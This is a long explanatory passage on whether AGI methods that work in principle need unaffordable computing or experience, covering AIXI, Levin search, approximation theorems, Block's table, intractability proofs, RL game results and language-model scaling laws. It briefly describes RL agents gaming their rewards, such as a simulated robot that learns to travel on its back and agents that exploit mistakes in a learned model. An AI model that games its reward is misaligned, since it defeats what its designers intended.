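Even the claim that AIXI would behave intelligently depends on an assumption about the programming language used for q. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that some languages give a large weight to a world in which any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI would then follow the routine and never discover that departing from it doesn't have this effect. So premise 1 of the dynamite argument, that the method would work given enough of the resource, can fail for AIXI even with unlimited computing.

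Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, is at least computable. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow, and AIXItl adopts the proposal with the highest estimate. A program could win by exaggerating, so AIXItl first searches for proofs that programs never overestimate, and ignores any program without such a proof. There are about 2^l programs to run for t steps each, so after the search for proofs every single decision still takes of the order of

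2^l × t

steps. Someone who already had the best of these programs could run it alone for t steps. The factor 2^l is the price of not knowing which program it is.

The computation required soon exceeds what is physically possible. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. Even if t were a single step, that would be enough for only one decision by AIXItl with l at about 400 bits, the length of fifty characters of text.

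Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes AIXItl as extraordinarily intelligent but physically infeasible. He puts the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, in the same class. He still recommends approximating such designs with systems that sample some of the possibilities and use inference to guide their choices, and he credits Hutter and his students with several relatively practical prototypes. Hutter's guarantees do not automatically carry over to these approximations, so claims about them need separate evidence.

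### Levin's search over programs

Leonid Levin published a similar idea in 1973, for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. His method runs all programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time, and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check. If an ℓ-bit program can solve the problem in t steps, including the check, the search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps.

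The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the problem. If one program can factor both six-digit and six-hundred-digit numbers, Levin's search is slower than that program by the same multiple in both cases. Computer scientists who study how running time grows with problem size usually ignore constant factors. By that convention, Levin's search is as fast as any possible algorithm for problems of this kind, including algorithms that nobody has discovered.

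If the best program is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, the constant factor is 2^1000, which is roughly 10^301. If the program takes a million steps, the search takes 10^307. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish after 10^289 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

In 2002 Hutter published an algorithm that reduces the factor to about 5, measured against the fastest program that provably solves the problem, but it also adds some overheads. These grow exponentially with the length of the program and of the proofs about it, so they can still require an enormous amount of computing.

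A better way to reduce the search time is to shorten the program, whose length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose someone devises a language whose basic commands already perform most of the steps needed, so that the same program takes only 30 bits. The factor falls from 10^301 to about a billion. At ten billion steps a second, the search that would have outlasted the universe takes about a day. Building knowledge of the problem into the language reduces the exponent, much as a higher exhaust velocity does for a rocket. But Levin's theorem doesn't show how to find such a language, which may be most of the work of building AGI.

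### Networks that exist but that training may not find

The universal approximation theorems also prove that a suitable network exists without showing how to find it. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single, large enough layer of units between input and output can closely approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. For a function of one input, two units that switch on at different points can together make a bump of any height and width, and a row of narrow bumps can closely follow any continuous curve.

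A similar construction works for many inputs, but the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten bumps along each input, d inputs require 10^d bumps. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and would need 10^784 bumps, one for every possible picture with ten shades of grey per pixel. Such a network is in effect a list of pictures with an answer for each. Functions with more structure can need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't identify those functions.

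It also doesn't explain how to set the network's parameters. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that, even for a network of three units, deciding whether any setting fits a given set of examples exactly is NP-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most researchers believe that none exists.

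Blum and Rivest's theorem is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much computing training takes in practice. Engineers routinely train networks with billions of parameters. They accept an approximate fit, use more units than the task needs, and work with photographs and sentences rather than examples chosen to make training hard.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. Some models are insufficient in principle. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, however much data it has. But many arguments that seem to be about what a network could represent are actually about what it can learn from a feasible amount of data. LeCun, for example, argues that intelligence requires a model of the world and that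 language models lack one. A large enough network could represent such a model, so Guerzhoy considers the open question to be whether a network can learn it from text alone.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* disputes even the claim about representation. In it, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever be able to model cognition, because it takes place in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, where averages over the past are an unreliable guide to the future. They have identified a real condition, since an approximation theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate. But people also learn from the past and act in changing environments, and a machine only needs to do as well as they do.

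Gashler, Kindle and Smith (2015), in *A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition*, apply the sufficiency argument to a whole agent. They begin with a single network that maps the agent's current observations to an action, but reject it because many situations look alike to an agent without memory. They add a second network that updates a stored set of beliefs. If the store is large enough and both networks can approximate any function, this "memory+policy" agent can in theory choose actions as well as any other design. They therefore call it sufficient for general cognition, but impractical to train. Someone would have to tell the agent the right action for every region of its possible beliefs, and the agent could never do better than its teacher.

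Gashler and colleagues' own design, MANIC, separates learning from deciding. One network predicts how the agent's beliefs will change, another connects beliefs with images, and a third rates how desirable a situation is. A planner uses all three to compare possible courses of action. MANIC can improve its predictions by comparing them with what happens next, so it needs a teacher only to learn its priorities. Gashler and colleagues claim that this makes it both sufficient and practical. Learning without labels removes a large expense. But by "practical" they mean that existing methods can train the parts, and their proof of sufficiency allows the store of beliefs to be arbitrarily large. There may therefore be no single size at which an agent is both sufficient and practical.

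### A table that holds every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block described an even simpler machine in 1981. If a conversation has a maximum length, the number of possible conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle list every possible sequence of messages and store a sensible reply for each. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

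A judge who types 500 characters in total, choosing each from a set of 30, can produce more than 10^738 different sequences, and the table needs a path for each. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so a table that stored one entry on every atom could cover about 54 characters from the judge.

This doesn't affect Block's argument, which needs only a machine that is logically possible. He wants to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not just on the behaviour. In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws a different lesson from the table. Because the table exists in principle, nobody can truthfully say that no program could pass a test of fixed length. A critic has to say either that no program of feasible size could pass, or that passing would not show that the program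 has a mind. Aaronson argues that philosophers often treat the amount of computing a problem requires as a detail for engineers, when the difference between polynomial and exponential growth in that amount changes which claims are worth making.

Suppose a polynomial method needs n³ steps to handle a conversation of n characters, and an exponential method needs 2^n. When n is 100, the first needs a million steps and the second about 10^30. Doubling the budget lets the polynomial method handle conversations 26 per cent longer, but lets the exponential method handle only one more character. If B(t), the money available, doubles every two years, the exponential method gains one character every two years and would take centuries to handle a useful conversation.

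Aaronson admits that the distinction is rough. A running time of n^100 is polynomial but hopeless, and 1.0001^n is exponential but only about 1.1 when n is 1,000. Still, the table is a good example of how premise 1 can be true but uninformative about practice. People hold long conversations with a brain of fixed size, so if brains are computers, a far more compact program than Block's must exist. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to find that program.

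### A proof that learning from people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that no one could supply the computing required. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. They object that the AI field treats this possibility as if it implied feasibility in practice, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Their theorem is the closest published work to a mathematical version of the dynamite objection.

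They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time permits. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The examples contain no errors. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program of at most K bits exists. The task is to find, with some reasonable probability, a program A that satisfies

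Pr[A's behaviour in s is one that people might show] ≥ chance + ε(n).

Chance here means the success rate of behaviour picked at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them right, and the margin is 1/n², the required accuracy for situations of 100 bits is only 50.01 per cent.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for this task would solve a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In the puzzle, a data source labels each input 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must decide which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it several times on the puzzle's data and test each program it produced on fresh examples. If the best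 program beat a coin toss, the labels must follow a short rule. Otherwise they almost certainly don't. This would solve the puzzle quickly, contradicting Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

They conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that systems which seem to are "decoys". They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because if the pieces could be made and joined with a feasible amount of computing, the whole mind could be too. In their view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

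Even if the proof is sound, the theorem doesn't support a claim about the next few decades. An intractability result describes how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows as n increases. Unlike the formula for AIXItl, it doesn't give the amount needed at the size that matters. Finding the shortest tour through a set of stops is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians solved a case with 85,900 stops exactly. To support a date, van Rooij and colleagues would need to estimate n for human life and the computation needed at that n.

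### Whether the world supplies the worst case

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. The proof applies Dr. Ingenia's method to the puzzle's data, which assumes that the method works on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. But a method for learning human behaviour has to work only on human behaviour, so it could succeed at that and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. On his reading, the proof shows that no fast method can learn everything that has a short rule, which researchers have known in some form since the 1980s.

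Guerzhoy tests this by applying the proof to different examples. Nothing in it depends on the examples being about people, so the same proof would show that nobody can feasibly learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yet neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. Someone might reply that the networks only appear to succeed, so Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint. The proof would imply that this is intractable too.

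The low bar that van Rooij's group set for Dr. Ingenia weakens their argument here. They chose it to make the theorem stronger, because a task that is intractable even at 50.01 per cent is surely intractable at 99. But writing is a kind of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word of a text far better than chance. Their predictions are generally more accurate with more of the preceding text, so their advantage doesn't fade as the situation gets longer. A defender could say that the next word is too small a piece of behaviour to count, but the theorem was supposed to cover any finite set of behaviours.

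A hard problem can have cases whose structure makes them easy. The standard example, which Guerzhoy uses, is satisfiability: deciding whether some choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A or B or not C". In general this is NP-complete, but it is easy if every condition mentions only two items. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so one can follow the chain of forced choices and check for a contradiction. A proof that satisfiability is hard in general therefore doesn't show that the two-item case is hard.

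Human behaviour has plenty of structure. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey a grammar. A learner with suitable built-in assumptions can exploit this structure. For example, the convolutional networks that succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small detectors all over a picture, so they don't have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each part of it. This saves work in the same way as the shorter language does in Levin's search. Van Rooij's own group has at times stated a related condition. In a presentation reported by the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

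One might repair the proof by pointing to behaviour that really is unpredictable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the rule from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and carry out such algorithms with pen and paper. Learning gets easier if the training data include the intermediate steps, and it may be trivial if they include the algorithm's code. One could hide the steps on purpose, but nobody expects an AGI to guess the output of a cipher without the key.

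Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He says that nobody has shown whether the structure of human behaviour can be learned with reasonable resources. He seems to be right that AGI from data has not been proved intractable.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper on scepticism goes further and questions P ≠ NP, an assumption behind all such results. P ≠ NP is the unproven but widely held belief that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. If people are physical organisms, a physical process on Earth produced human-level language. If that task was intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy says he would rather doubt P ≠ NP than believe that something so unlikely happened.

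This argument counts against the broad claim in van Rooij's abstract that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It does little to weaken the theorem, because evolution did not learn from recorded examples of human behaviour. It also gives little reason to expect AGI soon. Evolution had to produce human language only once, at one level of difficulty, and took about four billion years. Trial and error on the scale of a planet is finite, but no company could repeat the whole process.

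Even with a repaired proof, the theorem would have another limit, because it concerns a different task from the one an AGI has. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people using only records of what they do. An AGI has to do intellectual work as well as people do, but it can work in its own way, try things out and check the results. For example, a computer can check every line of a mathematical proof written by a program, whether or not a human mathematician would have written the same one.

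### Whether efficiency is part of intelligence

AIXItl, Block's table and a compact program could in principle produce the same behaviour at very different costs. Whether they are equally intelligent depends on the definition. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed one in 2007 that measures an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where μ ranges over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect there. An agent scores well if it obtains reward in many environments, with simple ones counting for most. The formula contains no term for time, memory or money. AIXI gets the highest possible score, and a table that copied all of an agent's choices would get the same score as the agent.

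This definition separates capability from the amount of computing required, so a method can suffice for intelligence however much computing it needs. The dynamite objection concerns only that amount.

Pei Wang, who develops a reasoning system called NARS, rejects that separation. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power, must respond in real time, and has to accept tasks nobody prepared it for. Unlimited computing would remove the difficulty that intelligence exists to deal with. So for Wang, AIXI is not the limit of intelligence, and a proof about what AIXI could do does not establish premise 1.

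But Wang's definition doesn't settle premise 2, that the method needs more than anyone can pay for, because it requires resources to be finite but sets no maximum. A system that covered a continent with computers would still have too few for everything it might usefully do, so it could qualify as intelligent even though no one could come close to affording it.

François Chollet, a software engineer, took a position between these two in 2019. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his measure for each task is

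difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems start with the same 90 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 9,910. The denominators, prior knowledge plus experience, are 100 and 10,000, so the quick learner is a hundred times as intelligent on that task. Block's table scores very low because its prior knowledge includes every answer. A developer can raise a system's skill by adding training examples without making it any more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

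Computing, however, does not appear in the denominator of Chollet's definition. Given three examples of a new puzzle, a program that tried every possible rule, starting with the shortest, might find the right one after 10^301 attempts. By the definition it would look very intelligent, because it would have used hardly any experience. Chollet lists efficiency in computing, time and energy as other possible measures, and scores on ARC-AGI, the puzzle test he based on his definition, now appear beside a cost per task. Without such an addition, his definition makes capability depend on how much experience a system uses but not on how much computing.

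If a government spent a hundred trillion dollars on a machine that did most intellectual work as well as people, it would have an AGI in the ordinary sense, and the machine would change the economy whether or not it met Wang's definition of intelligence. An objector who used that definition to declare that expensive methods never produce real intelligence would therefore win the argument only by definition.

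The ordinary sense of AGI does include some efficiency, though, because work has deadlines. A program that needs 10^289 seconds to draft a contract does not do the job as well as a lawyer, so a system must run at a tolerable speed on existing hardware to count as an AGI. The resources used to find or train the system don't affect whether it counts. Two identical programs do the same work equally well, even if one was written in an afternoon and the other was found by a search that used a whole country's electricity.

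## How much experience reinforcement learners have needed

Hutter and Levin specified their methods completely, so they could prove what resources those methods would need. Nobody has such a proof for the RL systems that engineers build, so researchers have to measure the resources needed by experiment. They have mostly used games, because a program can play a game millions of times and the rules determine who won.

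### Backgammon, Atari and Go

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, looked at a position and estimated V, its chance of winning from there. After each move it shifted its earlier estimate a small way towards the new one. In its simplest form, the rule is

new V(before) = V(before) + α × [V(after) − V(before)].

With α = 0.1, an estimate of 50 per cent followed by one of 60 per cent rises to 51 per cent. At the end of the game the actual result replaces V(after), so over many games the estimates for earlier and earlier positions come to reflect who won. TD-Gammon played both sides and chose the moves with the best estimates.

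One version played 1.5 million games this way and then lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. A person who played 20 games a day for 30 years would play about 219,000, so the program played about seven times as many. Backgammon suits this kind of learning because the dice lead to new positions even when the program plays badly.

Reinforcement learners have needed far more practice than people to play Atari video games well. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, which combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned from the screen's pixels and the score. Researchers usually score agents on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100 per cent. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, looked up how long agents took to reach a median score of 100 per cent across 57 games. Rainbow, an improved DQN from 2017, took 18 million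 frames per game, which is 83 hours at 60 frames a second. The previous record was 70 million frames. The original DQN did not reach that score in 200 million frames, or about 926 hours. The human tester had practised each game for about two hours, so Rainbow needed some 40 times as long. It also needed a newly trained network for each game.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, with no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, about one sixty-seventh as many as AlphaGo Zero. The number of games understates its experience, because before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. At about 200 moves a game, that is some 1.6 trillion simulations. It could run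 them because its designers had given it the rules of Go, which are a perfect model of what can happen on the board.

### The runs that failed

These figures come from runs that worked. Littman's students mostly failed when they tried Tesauro's approach on other problems, and he says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that few of the uses people hoped for after TD-Gammon proved practical.

Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, described much the same experience two decades later. He accepted the sufficiency claim, writing that in principle a robust RL system "should be great at everything", and he believed that deep RL could work. But when people asked him whether it would solve their problem, he told them it wouldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70 per cent of the time.

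One of his reasons was that the results depended on luck. He trained an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, a tiny problem by the field's standards, ten times with identical settings and different random numbers, and three of the runs failed. A researcher therefore has to repeat an experiment to tell a bad idea from bad luck. If one run takes a million steps, trying 20 settings five times each takes 100 million, but the published figure may still be a million. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (2020) gives totals across all runs for two earlier sets of experiments on short StarCraft exercises, each with 100 settings. The first set used over 630 years of playing time, at about 6 years per run, and the second used over 10,500, at about 105 years per run.

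Some of the failures had little to do with the amount of experience. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for its speed, that learned to travel on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a flip was better than falling, and then that pushing itself along upside down was easier than learning to get up and run. It was stuck in the same way as the pebble collector that never leaves its beach. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy avoids this problem by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation forever. The proof also assumes a separate table entry for each situation, which is impractical for an agent that sees the world through a camera. Premise 1 of the dynamite argument is therefore in some doubt for the algorithms people use in practice.

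Irpan also thought that generality increased the amount of experience RL needed. RL can work without any knowledge of the task, but then it has to learn from experience things that an engineer could have written down. One DeepMind team had used 64 workers for more than 100 hours to train simulated bodies to run over obstacles, which is more than 6,400 processor-hours if each worker was one processor. Years earlier, another group had produced comparable movement on 2012 hardware without any training, using a program that planned with the physics simulator.

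When he wrote his essay eight years ago, he could find only two practical uses of deep RL, both at Google. He listed several ways it might improve. One was to use RL only to finish training a network that had learned the basics by other means, which is roughly how developers now use it on language models.

### Counting AlphaStar's years

The largest totals are measured in years and depend heavily on what is counted. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for teams of five, by playing against itself, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. OpenAI put its experience at about 45,000 years over ten months. OpenAI had earlier reported 180 years of play a day, or 900 counting each of the five characters separately. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that OpenAI simplified some of the rules, limited the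 choice of characters, designed the rewards by hand and hard-coded parts of the play.

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and cannot see most of what their opponent is doing. A network first learned to predict human players' actions from 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then trained 12 agents in a league for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were trained to beat all the others, and the other nine to find weaknesses in the main agents or the league as a whole. DeepMind needed a league because StarCraft strategies can beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, so an agent that plays only its latest self may cycle through strategies without improving. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players.

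In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) uses AlphaStar to argue that present methods learn too slowly to lead to AGI any time soon. Bouchard puts AlphaStar's self-play at 60,000 years. For comparison, he deliberately overestimates human practice by imagining a player who turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth, which adds up to 23 years. By these figures, AlphaStar had about 2,600 times as much practice as the human.

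The 60,000 years cannot belong to one agent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version trained for 14 days, gave each agent "up to 200 years" of play. In an online question session with Vinyals and Silver, Vinyals explained that 200 years was the most that any agent had, and that it came to about 10 million games. The final version trained for longer. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the system learned from about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, and an agent acted about every 0.37 seconds of game time. Over 44 days, that gives

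50,000 × 0.37 × 44 days ≈ 2,200 years

per agent. It may be half as much, because the system used each piece of experience twice and the 50,000 may include both uses. For all 12 agents the total is between about 13,400 and 26,700 years. *TStarBot-X* (2020) gives a figure that allows a rough check, 192,000 matches running at once across the league. At normal speed, 44 days of that would be about 23,000 years.

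So 60,000 years makes sense only as a total for a whole league, and it is more than twice the total these figures suggest for the final league. Counting both players in every match would bring that total closer to 60,000 years.

| What one counts | Years of play | Multiple of 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, January 2019, at most | 200 | 9 |
| One agent, final version (estimate) | 1,100–2,200 | 48–96 |
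| All 12 agents, final version (estimate) | 13,400–26,700 | 580–1,160 |
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 |

The count for one agent is fairer for comparing how fast a person and a machine learn, because a human professional also improves by playing against people who are learning, and Bouchard's 23 years leave out those opponents' practice. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports about 20 million publicly available StarCraft II games with an average length of 11 minutes, so these recorded human games alone total about 420 years. AlphaStar still learned slowly. If we replace the imaginary player with one who practises eight hours a day for ten years, or 3.3 years in all, the final agent needed between 330 and 670 times as much practice.

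The dynamite objection, however, is about what a developer has to pay for, and DeepMind had to pay for the whole league. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating the training would cost $3.2 million at cloud prices: 12 agents, each using 32 of Google's AI processors, at $8 an hour per processor for 1,056 hours. This leaves out the ordinary processors that ran the games and all earlier experiments. On the estimate in the table, a year of StarCraft cost between about $120 and $240, far less than a year of a professional's time, so a ratio of 2,600 in experience is a poor guide to the ratio in cost. The cost has also come down. *SCC*, a paper on a later StarCraft II agent, reports that the agent beat top professionals with about a tenth of the computation.

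### What each side brought to the game

Bouchard's ratio leaves out the recorded human games. Bouchard's earlier forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, counts them as 18.5 years of continuous play. The recorded games mattered more than their length suggests. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues varied the use of human data and rated the resulting agents. On their scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

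An agent that learned by RL alone scored 149. After up to 10 billion steps of training, or very roughly 117 years of play, it was still weaker than the easiest opponent. An agent that only imitated people scored 936, and adding RL raised this to just 1,020. The score reached 1,400 when the designers also penalised the agent for straying too far from human play, and 1,540 when they rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games.

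Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and it would have to get thousands of steps right before the aircraft became useful. Human games contain those steps. *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists exploration, and the long delay between an action and its result, among the difficulties of StarCraft. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it had a perfect model of the game to search with. A century of play was far too little for this algorithm to learn StarCraft, but the score of 149 doesn't prove that RL alone could never do so.

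People start with even more knowledge. A new StarCraft player can already see, use a mouse, read the labels and recognise a soldier or a wall. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked familiar. People took about two minutes to finish the original and over 20 minutes to finish some of the altered versions. Similarly, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II* reports that people pick up the basics of an exercise quickly and then spend a long time on precision, while RL agents learn the basics slowly and perfect them quickly.

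Nobody knows how many years of StarCraft play would equal the experience of a childhood, so we can't use the ratio between machine and human experience to determine whether brains have a better learning rule or just a better start. Either way, a developer has to supply that start from recorded data or more trial and error.

Bouchard is more persuasive about what happens after training. AlphaStar stopped learning, while its opponents could keep studying it. Vinyals and colleagues tested it under anonymous accounts and acknowledge that this did not directly measure how well it would play against someone who faced it repeatedly. MaNa, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an early version, later beat another version. That is weak evidence for Bouchard, since the version he beat was a prototype with only seven days of training.

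### Atari in two hours

The best evidence that RL can learn from less experience comes from Atari games. *Learning to Focus* (2025) describes a test called Atari 100k, in which an agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames per game, according to *From Observations to Events* (2026), or an hour and 51 minutes of play. Rainbow's 83 hours were 45 times as long. The comparison is rough because the 26 games are only some of the full 57.

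In 2021 an agent called EfficientZero averaged almost twice the human score on these games, and its median score was slightly above the human one. It was a modified version of MuZero, the DeepMind program that learns a model and plans with it. MuZero averaged only about 56 per cent of the human score with the same two hours. Most of the changes were to how the agent learned and used its model. For example, EfficientZero compared the situation it had predicted with the one that followed, so it could learn from every screen, even when the score didn't change.

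Such a model, usually called a world model, estimates

p(next state, reward | state, action)

from the agent's past play. The agent can then practise against the model's predictions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that, if the model is accurate enough, the agent needs the real game only to build and correct the model.

Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns its behaviour entirely in this imagined play. The third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without any human examples. It took up to 100 million steps, nearly two months of play at 20 steps a second. The designers helped by rewarding the items that lead up to a diamond and making blocks easier to break. On Atari 100k, its first reported mean was a little above the human score,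 but its median was about half the human score, because a few very high scores raised the mean despite many poor ones.

An agent can also learn from less experience without planning ahead. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of a descendant of DQN, trained it several times on each step of play, and periodically reset part of the network to keep it from overfitting to its earliest data. Their agent, BBF, scored slightly above the human level on an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the runs.

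More recent work has brought improvements other than higher scores. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) uses a single network to play all 26 games, whereas most of these agents need a separate one for each. It reports 110.4 per cent of the human score, below EfficientZero's mean of five years earlier but about level with STORM, which uses 26 separate models and twice the storage.

How much of this progress is due to RL depends on what was added to it. A world model learns by predicting what comes next and checking the prediction against what happens in the game, so by the ordinary definition that part isn't RL. Prediction also provides much more information than reward, since a screen has thousands of pixels and the reward is one number, often zero. RL still selects the actions, which determine the screens the model learns from. BBF's gain is closer to RL proper, because much of it comes from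 reusing the same rewards more often.

Both approaches replace experience with computing. An agent that practises in imagination, or goes over each step eight times, does more calculation for every second of play. On Atari this is worthwhile, since *Mixture-of-World Models* took about three and a half hours per game on ordinary graphics cards. In terms of the dynamite argument, these agents need less experience, which can be slow to collect, and more computing, which has been getting cheaper for decades.

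### When each trial is slow

Irpan wrote that deep RL's successes came on problems where almost unlimited experience was easy to generate and the reward was clear and hard to cheat. Often the designers had also simplified the problem, or the agent could play against itself. Few jobs have these features. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) names self-driving vehicles as an application held back by the number of samples required.

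Outside games, RL has sometimes succeeded with few trials. Irpan cites a Google system that designed neural networks and was rewarded for their accuracy. Each trial required training a whole network, but the system found an excellent design after 12,800 trials. He thinks it succeeded because the reward was so informative: a design change that raised accuracy from 70 to 71 per cent immediately raised the reward. A scientist choosing a research topic may wait years for a less reliable signal of whether the choice was good.

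What agents learn in one setting is also often useless in another, even within the same game. Irpan describes an experiment in which pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. Agents that had played well against their training partner did badly against opponents from other runs. The experience in one run was therefore not enough to learn laser tag by the standard we apply to humans, who are expected to play new opponents without retraining.

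If a laboratory could run 10,000 week-long experiments at once, an agent that needed as many trials as AlphaGo Zero (4.9 million) would take 490 weeks, or more than nine years. A 45-fold reduction in trials, like the one on Atari, would cut that to 11 weeks. But the Atari console has fixed rules and 128 bytes of working memory, so a network can learn to predict its games from a couple of hours of screens. A cell or a market is much harder to predict, and an agent that trains in a bad model of one will learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

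## What each further gain from scaling costs

The Atari agents that learned from two hours of play made up for the missing experience with extra computation. Developers of language models also rely on extra computation, and they have measured how much it improves their models. The resulting scaling laws are the closest thing AI has to the rocket equation. But most of them are curves fitted to past results, so they are a less certain guide to amounts of computation that nobody has tried.

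### Pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its error on that token is −ln p. The average error over a large body of text is the loss, L. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 13.5 per cent would have a loss of 2.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell as a power of the training compute C:

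L ∝ C^(−α), with α about 0.05.

Multiplying the compute by k therefore divides the loss by k^0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent. Halving the loss requires k^0.05 to equal 2, so k is 2^20, or about a million. If one model cost a million dollars to train, a model with half its loss would cost about a trillion.

The 2020 exponent is now mainly of historical interest. As *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts, Kaplan's group advised developers to increase model size faster than the amount of data, while a 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same pace. The 2022 study, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, fitted a different formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

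L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

By this formula, no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides the compute between N and D in the best way, the rest of the loss falls roughly as C^(−0.154), so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. A loss of 2 can therefore never fall to 1, but halving its avoidable part, 0.31, takes far less than a million-fold increase in compute. These numbers are uncertain. In 2024, researchers at the research institute Epoch AI refitted data from the same study and got a higher minimum loss and a factor of about 50 per halving. The largest developers rarely publish such curves for their newest models.

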